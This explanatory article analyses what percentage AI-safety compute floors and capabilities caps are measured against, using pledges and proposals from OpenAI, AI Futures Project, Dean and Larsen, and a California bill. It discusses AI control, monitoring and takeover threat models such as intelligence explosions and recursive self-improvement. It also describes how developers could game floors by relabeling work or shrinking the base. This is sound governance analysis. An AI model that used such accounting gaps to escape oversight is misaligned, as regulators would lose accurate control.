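# What a percentage AI safety floor is a percentage of: defining the compute and labor base

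## How a percentage safety floor works

A percentage safety floor is a rule or pledge under which an AI developer must devote at least a stated share of its resources to safety work. Safety work includes research on making AI models behave as people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods of monitoring and controlling models. The base is the total from which that share is calculated. A 20 percent floor requires far more computing for safety if the base is all of the company's computing than if it is only the computing used for one new model.

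### What a developer has to divide

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, depend on data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Compute and labor suit a percentage floor because an hour on a chip or an hour of an engineer's time spent on safety can't be spent on something else. Data and algorithms make a poor base. A safety team can use a dataset without taking it away from anyone else, so "20 percent of the data" means little.

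Compute comes from specialized chips in data centers, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). One chip in use for one hour is a GPU-hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI uses this unit in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026), which names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most capacity in 2025–2026. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

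Companies use the chips for final training runs, the large computations that produce models meant for release or internal use. Before and during these runs, researchers also use the chips to train small models to test ideas, generate artificial training data, and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026) examined three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found that final runs took a minority of research spending on compute at each.

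Inference means running an existing model. External inference serves customers, while internal inference serves the company itself, for example when its engineers use a model to write code, testers evaluate a model, or a model generates training data for its successor. Research compute is all the computing used to build, improve or study models, including safety research and the internal inference that supports any of this. The other two categories are smaller. Safeguard classifiers are models that watch other models' inputs and outputs for misuse. Idle compute consists of chips that the company owns or rents but is not using. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts spares, downtime and new racks not yet started as idle compute.

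Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* broadly divides the work people do on a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, now do much of both. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At Anthropic, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Agents do the work of staff but run on chips, so an accountant can count the same hour of work twice, once as labor and again as internal inference.

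Labor and compute also limit each other, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and compute is useful only when someone has experiments worth running. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, with human and AI labor counted together. If safety research followed the same equation, a safety team with a fifth of the research compute but a twentieth of the labor would achieve about 9 percent of what the whole research organization could achieve on the same problems. With a fifth of both, it would achieve 20 percent. A floor on compute alone can therefore leave a safety team with more chips than its people and agents can use well.

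### Why set a floor at all

The usual worry is that models will become more capable faster than people learn to make them safe. OpenAI, which is trying to automate AI research, wrote in September 2026 that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Alignment is the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety specialists share this worry. Safety research also needs chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that some research agendas need large amounts of compute in advance, to do the science, and others need it while models run, to monitor them more closely. The same chips are also in demand for serving customers and developing new models.

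A percentage has an advantage over a fixed sum when budgets grow quickly, because it grows with them. Anthropic's compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year. At that rate, a fixed safety budget that started the year at 20 percent of spending would be about 5 percent of spending by the end.

Compute is also easier to check than most alternatives. Sastry and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure and verify it, whereas human skill is hard to measure. Wheatley (2026) quotes Anthropic making a similar point in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

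Safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a share of compute does not directly measure a company's effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes this caveat to Anthropic. A company could run an excellent safety program on a small share of its chips, and a high floor might lead it to run wasteful experiments. The think tank IFP prefers a conditional approach, in which incentives to move compute and talent toward safety or wider use of AI begin only once automated research crosses a risk threshold. That approach also requires defining the resources and measuring how much of them moved.

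### The rule and the shortfall

Let S be the safety work a developer does over some period, B the base over the same period, and f the floor written as a fraction. The rule is

S ≥ fB

and a developer that breaks it has a shortfall, or gap, of

G = fB − S.

The safety share is S, the resources given to safety, divided by B, the base. A drafter has to state whether B includes S, because 20 percent of the whole equals 25 percent of the rest. A developer that gives 20 units in 100 to safety has 80 left, and 20 is a quarter of 80. The two readings are easy to confuse, and a company that reads "20 percent" as 20 percent of the rest lowers its obligation from 20 units in 100 to about 16.7.

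Suppose safety work (S) counts as part of the base (B), and a developer has a base of 100 units, 10 of which are safety work. A 20 percent floor requires 20 units of safety work, so the gap (G) is 10 units. The developer can close the gap in three ways.

| Move | Units moved | S afterwards | B afterwards | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel other work in the base as safety work | 10 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
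| Add new safety work | 12.5 | 22.5 | 112.5 | 20% |
| Take other work out of the base | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20% |

For a gap of G units and a floor of f, the three moves take G, G/(1 − f) and G/f units. Adding new safety work takes more than G units because it also enlarges the base, so at a 20 percent floor each added unit closes only 0.8 of a unit of the gap. Removing work from the base is the least efficient move, because each unit removed lowers the requirement by only 0.2 of a unit, or 0.05 at a 5 percent floor.

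A developer that actually moves 10 units from capabilities work to safety work reports the same figures as one that only relabels 10 units. An inspector can tell them apart only by examining the work itself. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult, since most research will probably serve both aims. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety work, so that competitors also benefit from any gain in capabilities. Dean and Larsen instead define capabilities work as any work that makes models at all more capable, even if it also improves safety.

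Those remedies protect S. The base, B, needs different protection because only much larger changes to it matter. In the example, excluding a one-unit experiment from B closes a fiftieth of the gap, whereas relabelling the same experiment as safety work would close a tenth. To close much of the gap by shrinking B, a developer has to exclude a whole category of work or shift work to another company. Even excluding whole categories may not be enough. In an illustrative split by Dean and Larsen, external inference takes 21 percent of a developer's compute and idle chips take 7 percent. Excluding both from a base of 100 units would lower the requirement by 5.6 units, a little over half the gap.

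Large moves are nonetheless practical and can be quick. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, not to escape a safety floor. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, and increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. If the base had been "compute used on Astra-class models", it would have shrunk from 100 units to about 41 in a week. The developer in the example would then have met its 20 percent floor without any new safety work, provided that its existing 10 units still counted. A base covering all research compute would have changed little.

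Two of the practices that most worry Dean and Larsen are using outside computers that the accounts miss, which lowers B, and misclassifying capabilities work as safety work, which inflates S. They note that both can happen without deliberate deception, as staff drift toward whatever improves the reported number.

### Research compute or all compute

The choice of base also determines what a floor controls. Suppose first that the base is research compute, and that all of it is either safety work, S, or capabilities work, C. Then B = S + C, and the rule becomes

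S/C ≥ f/(1 − f).

A 20 percent floor requires the developer to do at least one unit of safety work for every four units of capabilities work, regardless of how many customers it has.

Now widen the base to all compute. Write X for everything outside research, such as external inference and idle chips. The required ratio is then

S/C ≥ [f/(1 − f)] × (1 + X/C)

and it changes whenever X changes relative to C. Take a developer with 100 units of compute, 60 for research and 40 for customers, that does 12 units of safety work. That is 20 percent of research compute and 12 percent of all compute, so a floor of either kind, set at that level, is just satisfied. The developer then moves 30 units from customers to research. Under the research floor it now owes 18 units of safety work. Under the all-compute floor it still owes 12, and its capabilities work can grow from 48 units to 78. One unit of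 safety work for every four of capabilities work has become one for every six and a half, and the company remains in compliance.

The wide base can also err in the other direction. If the same developer had kept its research at 60 units and doubled its customer service from 40 to 80, its total would have reached 140. The all-compute floor would then have required 16.8 units of safety work, even though its research had not changed.

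That is a strong argument for the narrower base if the floor is meant to keep safety research in step with capabilities research. The wider base's one real merit is that a developer gains nothing by moving work between categories inside it. Relabeling a data-generation job as "customer service" shrinks a research base but not an all-compute base. A drafter who prefers the wider base can still control the ratio of safety to capabilities research by adding a second floor. AI Futures Project, for instance, pairs a safety minimum with a minimum for external inference. At its example levels of 25 and 70 percent, at most 5 percent of compute remains for capabilities work.

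### What a drafter has to decide

Existing safety percentages don't share a common base. AI Futures Project sets its safety minimum as a share of a company's total compute. EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's own estimate of about 6 percent for a week in July 2026, which is a share of research compute. Before choosing a number, a drafter therefore needs to know what percentages the same developer's accounts would give under different bases.

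The drafter can then decide whether to count only the final training runs or also the experiments around them. The drafter also decides whether to include external inference, which may be a large part of the total, and internal inference, some of which is effectively research. Labor can be measured by counting people, pay or agents, but agents could be counted twice, as both labor and compute. For some companies, outsiders cannot separate staff from compute. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate staffing from other expenses in Anthropic's spending.

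The base also depends on whose computers count. A developer may have affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner), and it may rent computers from cloud providers or buy work from contractors. AI Futures Project describes one such arrangement, in which an outside company generates training data on its own chips and sends back the results.

Finally, the drafter needs a unit, a reporting period and someone to check the figures. Existing accounting practice is of limited help. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only two earlier sets of open guidelines for counting AI costs and compute, one of them from an industry body. Dean and Larsen suggest a public compute allocation disclosure, in which a developer would report how it divides its compute among uses, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the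 report. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Once the base is defined and can be measured, the drafter can choose a value for f.

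## What pledges and proposals have taken a percentage of

### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

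Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all told Fortune that the team never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular budget was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

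The sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account. The sources disagreed only about when the trouble started. Five said it worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had lacked compute from the beginning.

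Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 is harder to say, because nobody had defined how much compute it had promised. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team about 10 months into the 48-month period. If it had planned to spread a single 20 percent evenly over the four years, only about 4 percent was due by then. An allocation far below 20 percent could therefore break the pledge on one reading and satisfy it on another. The refused requests are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because the company could have told the team if it meant to supply most of the compute later.

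In 2024, in answer to questions from US senators, OpenAI wrote that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over "a multi-year period". It said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI on this point. It described Superalignment as the company's "chief basic research bet" and said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the purpose in 2023 was to solve "superintelligence alignment", whereas in 2024 it was "AI safety". The base stayed the same, but the later wording allowed a wider range of work to count toward the 20 percent. For example, work to stop a current chatbot from giving dangerous answers would count under the later wording and probably not under the earlier one.

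The base was also ambiguous, because a company can "secure" compute by installing chips or by signing a contract for chips that will arrive later. Suppose a developer's installed chips supply 1 unit of compute a year, and a signed contract will raise that to 3 units a year from the second year. Over four years, the installed chips would supply 4 units, and the installed and contracted chips together would supply 10, so a fifth would be either 0.8 units or 2 units.

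OpenAI also did not specify whether the pledge was a share of a stock (its chips) or a flow (the GPU-hours they supply). If it had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years, safety researchers would have had a fifth of the original fleet's output every year. If it had instead promised a fifth of one year's GPU-hours, to be delivered over four years, they would have averaged a quarter as much per year. Under the second reading, OpenAI could also deliver nearly all of the compute just before the four years end in July 2027.

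### A frozen base in a growing company

The words "to date" matter more than any of these ambiguities, because they fix the base at its July 2023 level while the company keeps growing. A developer whose compute triples every year might have 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in successive years, for a total of 40. The table shows safety's share of each year's compute under four readings of "20 percent".

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Safety compute over four years |
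|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8 units |
| A fifth of the first year's compute, supplied every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8 units |
| A fifth of the first year's compute, spread evenly over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2 units |
| The same fifth, with most of it in the fourth year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2 units |

The last row assumes 0.01 units in each of the first three years and 0.17 in the fourth. The most generous reading yields 40 times as much safety compute as the two least generous. A reader could take "20 percent" to mean a fifth of all compute while the company means a fifth of one early year's compute, spread over four years, and both readings would fit the pledge's wording.

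In general, if compute grows by a factor of g each year and the floor f applies to the first year's compute, a developer that supplies the same amount every year gives safety a share of

f / g^(t − 1)

in year t. With f at 20 percent, the share in the fourth year is 2.5 percent if compute doubles annually, 0.7 percent if it triples and 0.3 percent if it quadruples.

Tripling is a cautious assumption for a frontier developer, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. If Anthropic had pledged an annual amount equal to a fifth of its 2023 compute spending of $433 million, it would owe about $22 million a quarter, or 0.2 percent of the nearly $10 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

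Those figures cover Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and they measure spending rather than chips. When computing gets cheaper, a company's capacity grows faster than its spending, so a pledge measured in 2023 GPU-hours would shrink as a share of capacity even faster than the spending figures suggest.

A frozen base makes budgeting easy because everyone knows the amount in advance, but such a pledge would be clearer as a plain number of GPU-hours. A percentage pledge grows with the company only if its base is recalculated every reporting period.

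### Floors proposed in 2026

AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal sets two floors as percentages of a company's current compute, so the required amounts grow with the company. At least 70 percent would go to external inference and at least 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes. The safety floor would start at around 5 percent, so that little would go wrong even if a company in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would raise the floor only after adjusting the rules until the compute was producing safety progress without much capabilities progress.

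AI Futures Project expects safety compute to produce some capabilities progress even at the higher level. When it models the effect of the two floors, it assumes that 5 percent of compute goes to capabilities work and that the 25 percent for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. This makes the effective share for capabilities 10 percent.

It also doubts that any constant percentage is ideal. A constant share causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, but the project would prefer the delay to come later, when models are more dangerous and could help more with safety research. It therefore wants the government to measure models' abilities and adjust the percentages accordingly.

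The proposal defines the base as companies' "compute", and its example percentages are so high that whether anyone can comply depends on what that word covers. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative split, 7 percent of chips are idle. If the base includes idle chips, a company with 100 units has only 93 in use and can't meet the floors for customers and safety, which total 95. If the base excludes idle chips, the floors require 65.1 and 23.3 of the 93 units, leaving 4.7 for capabilities work. AI Futures Project probably means the narrower base, since it describes a stricter version with a 100 percent floor for external inference, under which any other compute would have to sit idle. No company with idle chips could comply with that version if those chips counted toward the base.

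Companies could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside nonprofits. A company that gives away 25 of its 100 units has given 25 percent of its original total but 33 percent of what it has left. A drafter has to keep donated compute in the base, or a donation will count twice, once as safety work and once as a reduction of the total.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, ties the floor to a capability level instead of a date. It asks companies to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests, and to keep raising the share after that. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of a damaging 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, scores 169.

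ptd bases both the percentage and the capability level on an analogy with nuclear power. For the percentage, ptd cites sources that put safety at a minimum of 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and takes the midpoint, 25 percent. For the capability level, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, so a model at 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous as one at 169. Multiplying the $3–6 billion of damage from the Binance hack by 150 gives $450–900 billion, a range that includes ptd's $700 billion figure for the Chernobyl disaster.

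ptd admits that the doubling rule is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". The 25 percent has a different weakness, which is that its base changes between the two industries. The nuclear figure is a share of what it costs to build a plant, and much of that money buys safety equipment for the plant itself. The closest equivalent in AI would be the cost of making and running one model safely, including its monitoring. A share of a company's compute is a different quantity, and the demand for "25% compute for safety" does not settle whether it means research compute or all compute. The choice matters a good deal, since 25 percent of all compute is more than a third of research compute at any company that spends less than three quarters of its chips on research.

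ptd accepts that 25 percent is too little at that stage. On one forecast that ptd cites, AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything arrives at about 210 points, only 5 points later. The case for the proposal is political. Companies might agree to it, and it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

Some scientists have called for a third of research budgets to go to safety, which makes the base money rather than chips. A research budget pays for staff as well as compute, so two companies could each put a third toward safety while one spends it mostly on chips and the other mostly on staff. Research budgets also exclude the cost of serving customers, unless a company counts shared data centers as a research expense. The call does not specify how to divide such shared costs, or whether a company should value chips it owns at their purchase price or their rental price.

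### Caps on capabilities work

Other recent proposals set a maximum share for capabilities work instead of a minimum for safety. Dean and Larsen would limit capabilities work to 15 percent of compute, though their worked example uses 20 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place. They say they are not very confident in any one detail.

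The base is all of a company's compute, including idle chips, measured in GPU-hours. The capped amount includes research and the part of external inference that later feeds into training, for example when a company trains a new model on its old model's answers to customers. The worked example divides 100 units as follows, with rounding.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
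| Capabilities research and development | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers, later used in training | 2 | 1 |
| Serving customers, not used in training | 19 | 51 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 11 |
| Research and development without capabilities gains | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The capped uses, shown in the first two rows, fall from 66 units to 20. Most of the freed compute goes to customers. Research that does not advance capabilities, which includes safety research, gains only 7 units, rising from 4 to 11 percent of all compute. But its share of research compute rises from about 6 percent to 37 percent, because capabilities research shrinks so much.

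Whether a cap works depends on how it defines capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still slows AI progress when companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid it. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress, and they are willing to ignore activities that use little compute. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They reject it because a company should be able to use its remaining compute on safety, and because customer access spreads power and knowledge about what models can do.

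If the boundary proves too hard to judge, they would accept ending the exemption for narrow safety research, narrow product development or both. A regulator can thus enforce a cap without defining safety work, by counting all research against it, but has to decide what safety work is to enforce a floor.

A developer also wants a small base under a floor but a large one under a cap. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute is at its 20 percent cap on capabilities work, then adds 25 units of new chips and leaves them idle. If idle chips count, the base is 125 units and the company may do 25 units of capabilities work instead of 20. Under a 25 percent safety floor, the same idle chips would add 6.25 units to its obligation. A drafter who copies the definition of the base from a floor into a cap, or the other way around, may therefore open a loophole that the original rule did not have.

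### California's proposed cap

In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap every quarter. Developers would also report monthly how much compute they use for safety and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he did not name them.

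The bill may also contain a floor. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the emergency services office could act once officials find that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit research on frontier models, delay their internal use, or require developers to devote a percentage of their computing power to "risk mitigation". In this account the limits depend on that finding, whereas the earlier report describes a cap that the office would simply review and adjust.

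Both descriptions give the base only as "computing power", which could mean research compute or all compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64 of the 100 units and other research takes 4. Suppose the state set a 50 percent cap and all the capabilities research counted as self-improvement. If the base were all compute, the company would have to cut that research to 50 units. If the base were research compute, it could keep at most 34 units, and only if it moved the other 30 to safety research. If it moved the freed compute to customers instead, it could keep only 4 units, because the base would shrink with every unit that left research.

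Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* gives the legislation's aim as ensuring that AI safety "keeps pace with innovation". A floor based on research compute would fit that aim best, for the reasons in the previous section. A cap meant mainly to slow self-improvement could be a percentage of all compute, if the definition excludes idle chips.

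The meaning of "self-improvement" matters as much. A person might design an experiment, ask an AI agent to write the code and then interpret the results. The cap covers most of a modern developer's capabilities work if such research counts as self-improvement, but much less if only research that AI systems run by themselves counts.

If the final bill contains both a cap and a floor, the drafters should give them the same base. A developer that inflated the total to loosen the cap would then have to do more safety work, and one that shrank the total to reduce its safety work would tighten its own cap.

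State senator Jerry McNerney has introduced another bill, which would temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI. A pause amounts to a cap of zero percent, the only cap that needs no base, because zero percent of any total is zero. A pause still requires a definition of the work that has to stop.

### When a cap and a floor amount to the same rule

If the base is research compute and all research counts as either safety or capabilities work, a safety floor of f is equivalent to a capabilities cap of 1 − f. A company that must use at least 20 percent of its research compute for safety may use at most 80 percent for capabilities.

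This equivalence fails if the two rules classify mixed work differently. Suppose a company's research consists of 10 units of pure safety work, 70 of pure capabilities work and 20 that serve both aims. The company meets a 20 percent floor that counts mixed work as safety, because its safety share is 30 percent. But it exceeds an 80 percent cap that counts mixed work as capabilities, as Dean and Larsen propose, because its capabilities share is 90 percent. While discussing a separate limit on which models companies may use for research, AI Futures Project mentions one way to remove the overlap. Companies could do safety research only within a published allocation of their compute.

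The equivalence also fails when the base is all compute, because a third group of uses, such as customer service and idle chips, can grow or shrink. Write x for that group's share of the total. A cap of c on capabilities then has the same effect as a safety floor of

1 − c − x

but only for as long as x stays fixed. In the capped example from Dean and Larsen, customer service that does not feed into training, safeguard classifiers and idle chips together take 69 percent. The 20 percent cap therefore matches an 11 percent floor. If the company then moved its 11 units of other research to customers, it would still comply with the cap while doing no safety research at all.

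An 11 percent floor on its own has the opposite problem, because it would not force the company to cut capabilities research. The company would need 7 more units of safety research if it started from the uncapped split and counted all 4 units of non-capabilities research as safety. It could take all 7 from serving customers and leave its 64 units of capabilities research untouched. A drafter who wants both less capabilities research and more safety research therefore needs two limits, such as the paired floors from AI Futures Project.

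*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines how much it matters where the extra safety compute comes from. In its economic model, a developer divides compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety research more time before each advance, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models and prolongs society's exposure to the risks at each capability level. In the model, the better source depends on how much customers would gain once frontier development is complete. If that gain is above a certain threshold, only customers should give up compute. Below the threshold, capabilities research should give up some too.

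In the baseline version, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research, so in these results a floor alone does nearly as well as a floor with a cap. But the regulator in the model can delay each new capability only up to a deadline, an assumption that limits how much a cap could achieve. Dean and Larsen would use the delay to put a more durable policy in place. The model does not test that benefit, because it compares ways of funding safety research.

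Gan also finds that little is lost by committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. AI Futures Project assumes that safety research does advance capabilities, by the equivalent of 5 percent of a company's compute. If so, a drafter has more reason to start with a low floor or add a cap.

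## How one developer's spending yields several percentages

Before choosing a value for f, a drafter would want to know how much safety work developers already do. Denain and Wu point out that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. Anthropic has estimated its own safety share, but only for one week and only as a share of research compute. To calculate the share on a different base, a drafter has to know how a company divides its research spending and how much compute it uses outside research.

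### Anthropic's estimate

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it used its compute from July 13 to July 20. IT之家 reports that about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research.

Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. It did not count work that advances both safety and capabilities as safety research, and it left out the compute that runs its safeguard classifiers. If work with both aims took 10 percent of research compute, counting it would raise the safety share from 6 to 16 percent. But a drafter who wants a figure that companies can't easily inflate would probably exclude that work too.

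IT之家 and EconoTimes agree on the 6 percent, but they disagree about what Anthropic's second published figure, 12 percent, is a percentage of. IT之家 reports that safety research took about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety research. If IT之家 is right, Anthropic's safety share would be about 12 percent, rather than 6, under a floor that covered only AI-driven research.

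One week is a short period for estimating a developer's safety share, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute in an ordinary week, 6 of them for safety. If it then starts a training run that uses 25 more units on new chips, its safety share falls to 4.8 percent, even though safety work still uses 6 units.

Anthropic was also growing quickly. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). You estimates that it spent more than that in the third quarter alone. Unless safety compute grew at the same rate, the July percentage was soon out of date.

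Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down. IT之家 notes that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. The 6 percent is therefore a rough guide to one company's normal practice in mid-2026.

### How much research spending goes to final training runs

Final training runs would be a far smaller base for a floor than all research compute. Denain and Wu estimated the difference for OpenAI, a frontier developer, and for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column below shows a 20 percent floor on final training runs as a share of all research compute.

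| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | Safety work required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 2.5% |

Relative to each company's research, the same rule would require more than twice as much from MiniMax as from OpenAI. A company that learns from its competitors can skip some experiments, so final runs may take a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax fits this explanation, as Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

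They took the Chinese companies' research spending from documents filed for their stock market listings in January 2026, and OpenAI's from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Because a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it, they matched each period of spending at the Chinese companies with models released one quarter later.

They then estimated what the final runs had cost. For most models, they started from the number of calculations in the training run, which Epoch AI records in a database, and used the formula

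cost = calculations / (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

where peak chip speed is in calculations per second and utilization is the fraction of that speed a chip achieves in practice. For the main stage of training they assumed a utilization of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

A run of 10^24 calculations on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 calculations per second, needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25 percent utilization. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $2.2 million. It would cost $1.2 million if utilization and price were both at the favorable end of their ranges, and $5.6 million if both were at the unfavorable end. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain quantities to see how far the totals could vary.

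The results are sensitive to individual models. Excluding the Hailuo video models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. One of those models may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. The comparison is imperfect because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the research total.

Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its reported research spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not the hardware it owns. Including that hardware would raise the total and make the final runs a smaller fraction of it. OpenAI's figure is two years old and may not describe how it divides its research compute now.

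The percentages also measure spending rather than calculations. Final training runs keep chips busier than experiments do, since experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose each dollar buys twice as many calculations in a final run as in other research. OpenAI's final runs, which made up 9.6 percent of research spending, would then account for 17.5 percent of the calculations. A floor based on final runs would therefore have a larger base, relative to all research, if the base were measured in calculations.

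None of these errors is large enough to make the two bases similar. Even at MiniMax, more than three quarters of research compute spending went to something other than final runs.

### Four bases for the same developer

The remaining categories come from Dean and Larsen's uncapped example. The developer uses 68 of its 100 units for research, including internal inference. Of those 68, 64 go to capabilities research and 4 to other research. Another 21 units serve customers, 4 run safeguard classifiers, and 7 are idle.

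Suppose that all 4 units of other research are safety work, and that final training runs take 9.6 percent of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. The developer's safety share then depends on the base as follows.

| Base | Units in the base | Safety share | Units of safety work a 20% floor requires | Safety share if classifiers count as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 100 | 4.0% | 20.0 | 8.0% |
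| Compute in use | 93 | 4.3% | 18.6 | 8.6% |
| Research compute | 68 | 5.9% | 13.6 | 11.1% |
| Final training runs | 6.5 | 61% | 1.3 | 123% |

The developer does the same 4 units of safety work in every row. Under a 5 percent floor, roughly where AI Futures Project would start, the developer would comply if the base were research compute but not if it were all compute. Under a 20 percent floor, the developer would need to do five times as much safety work if the widest base were used, but could cut its safety work by two thirds and still comply if the narrowest were used.

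If Anthropic had divided its nearly $10 billion of third-quarter spending in these proportions, about $400 million would have gone to safety. A floor of 20 percent of all compute would have required about $2 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for 20 percent of research compute and $130 million for 20 percent of final training runs.

The developer could meet a safety floor based on research compute by moving 9.6 units from capabilities research to safety. If it took the compute from serving customers instead, it would need to move 12 units, because its research total would also grow. Under a floor based on all compute, it would need to move 16 units from either source.

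Idle chips make little difference in the example, but adding 50 units of idle compute would lower safety's share of all compute to 2.7 percent, while its share of compute in use would stay at 4.3 percent.

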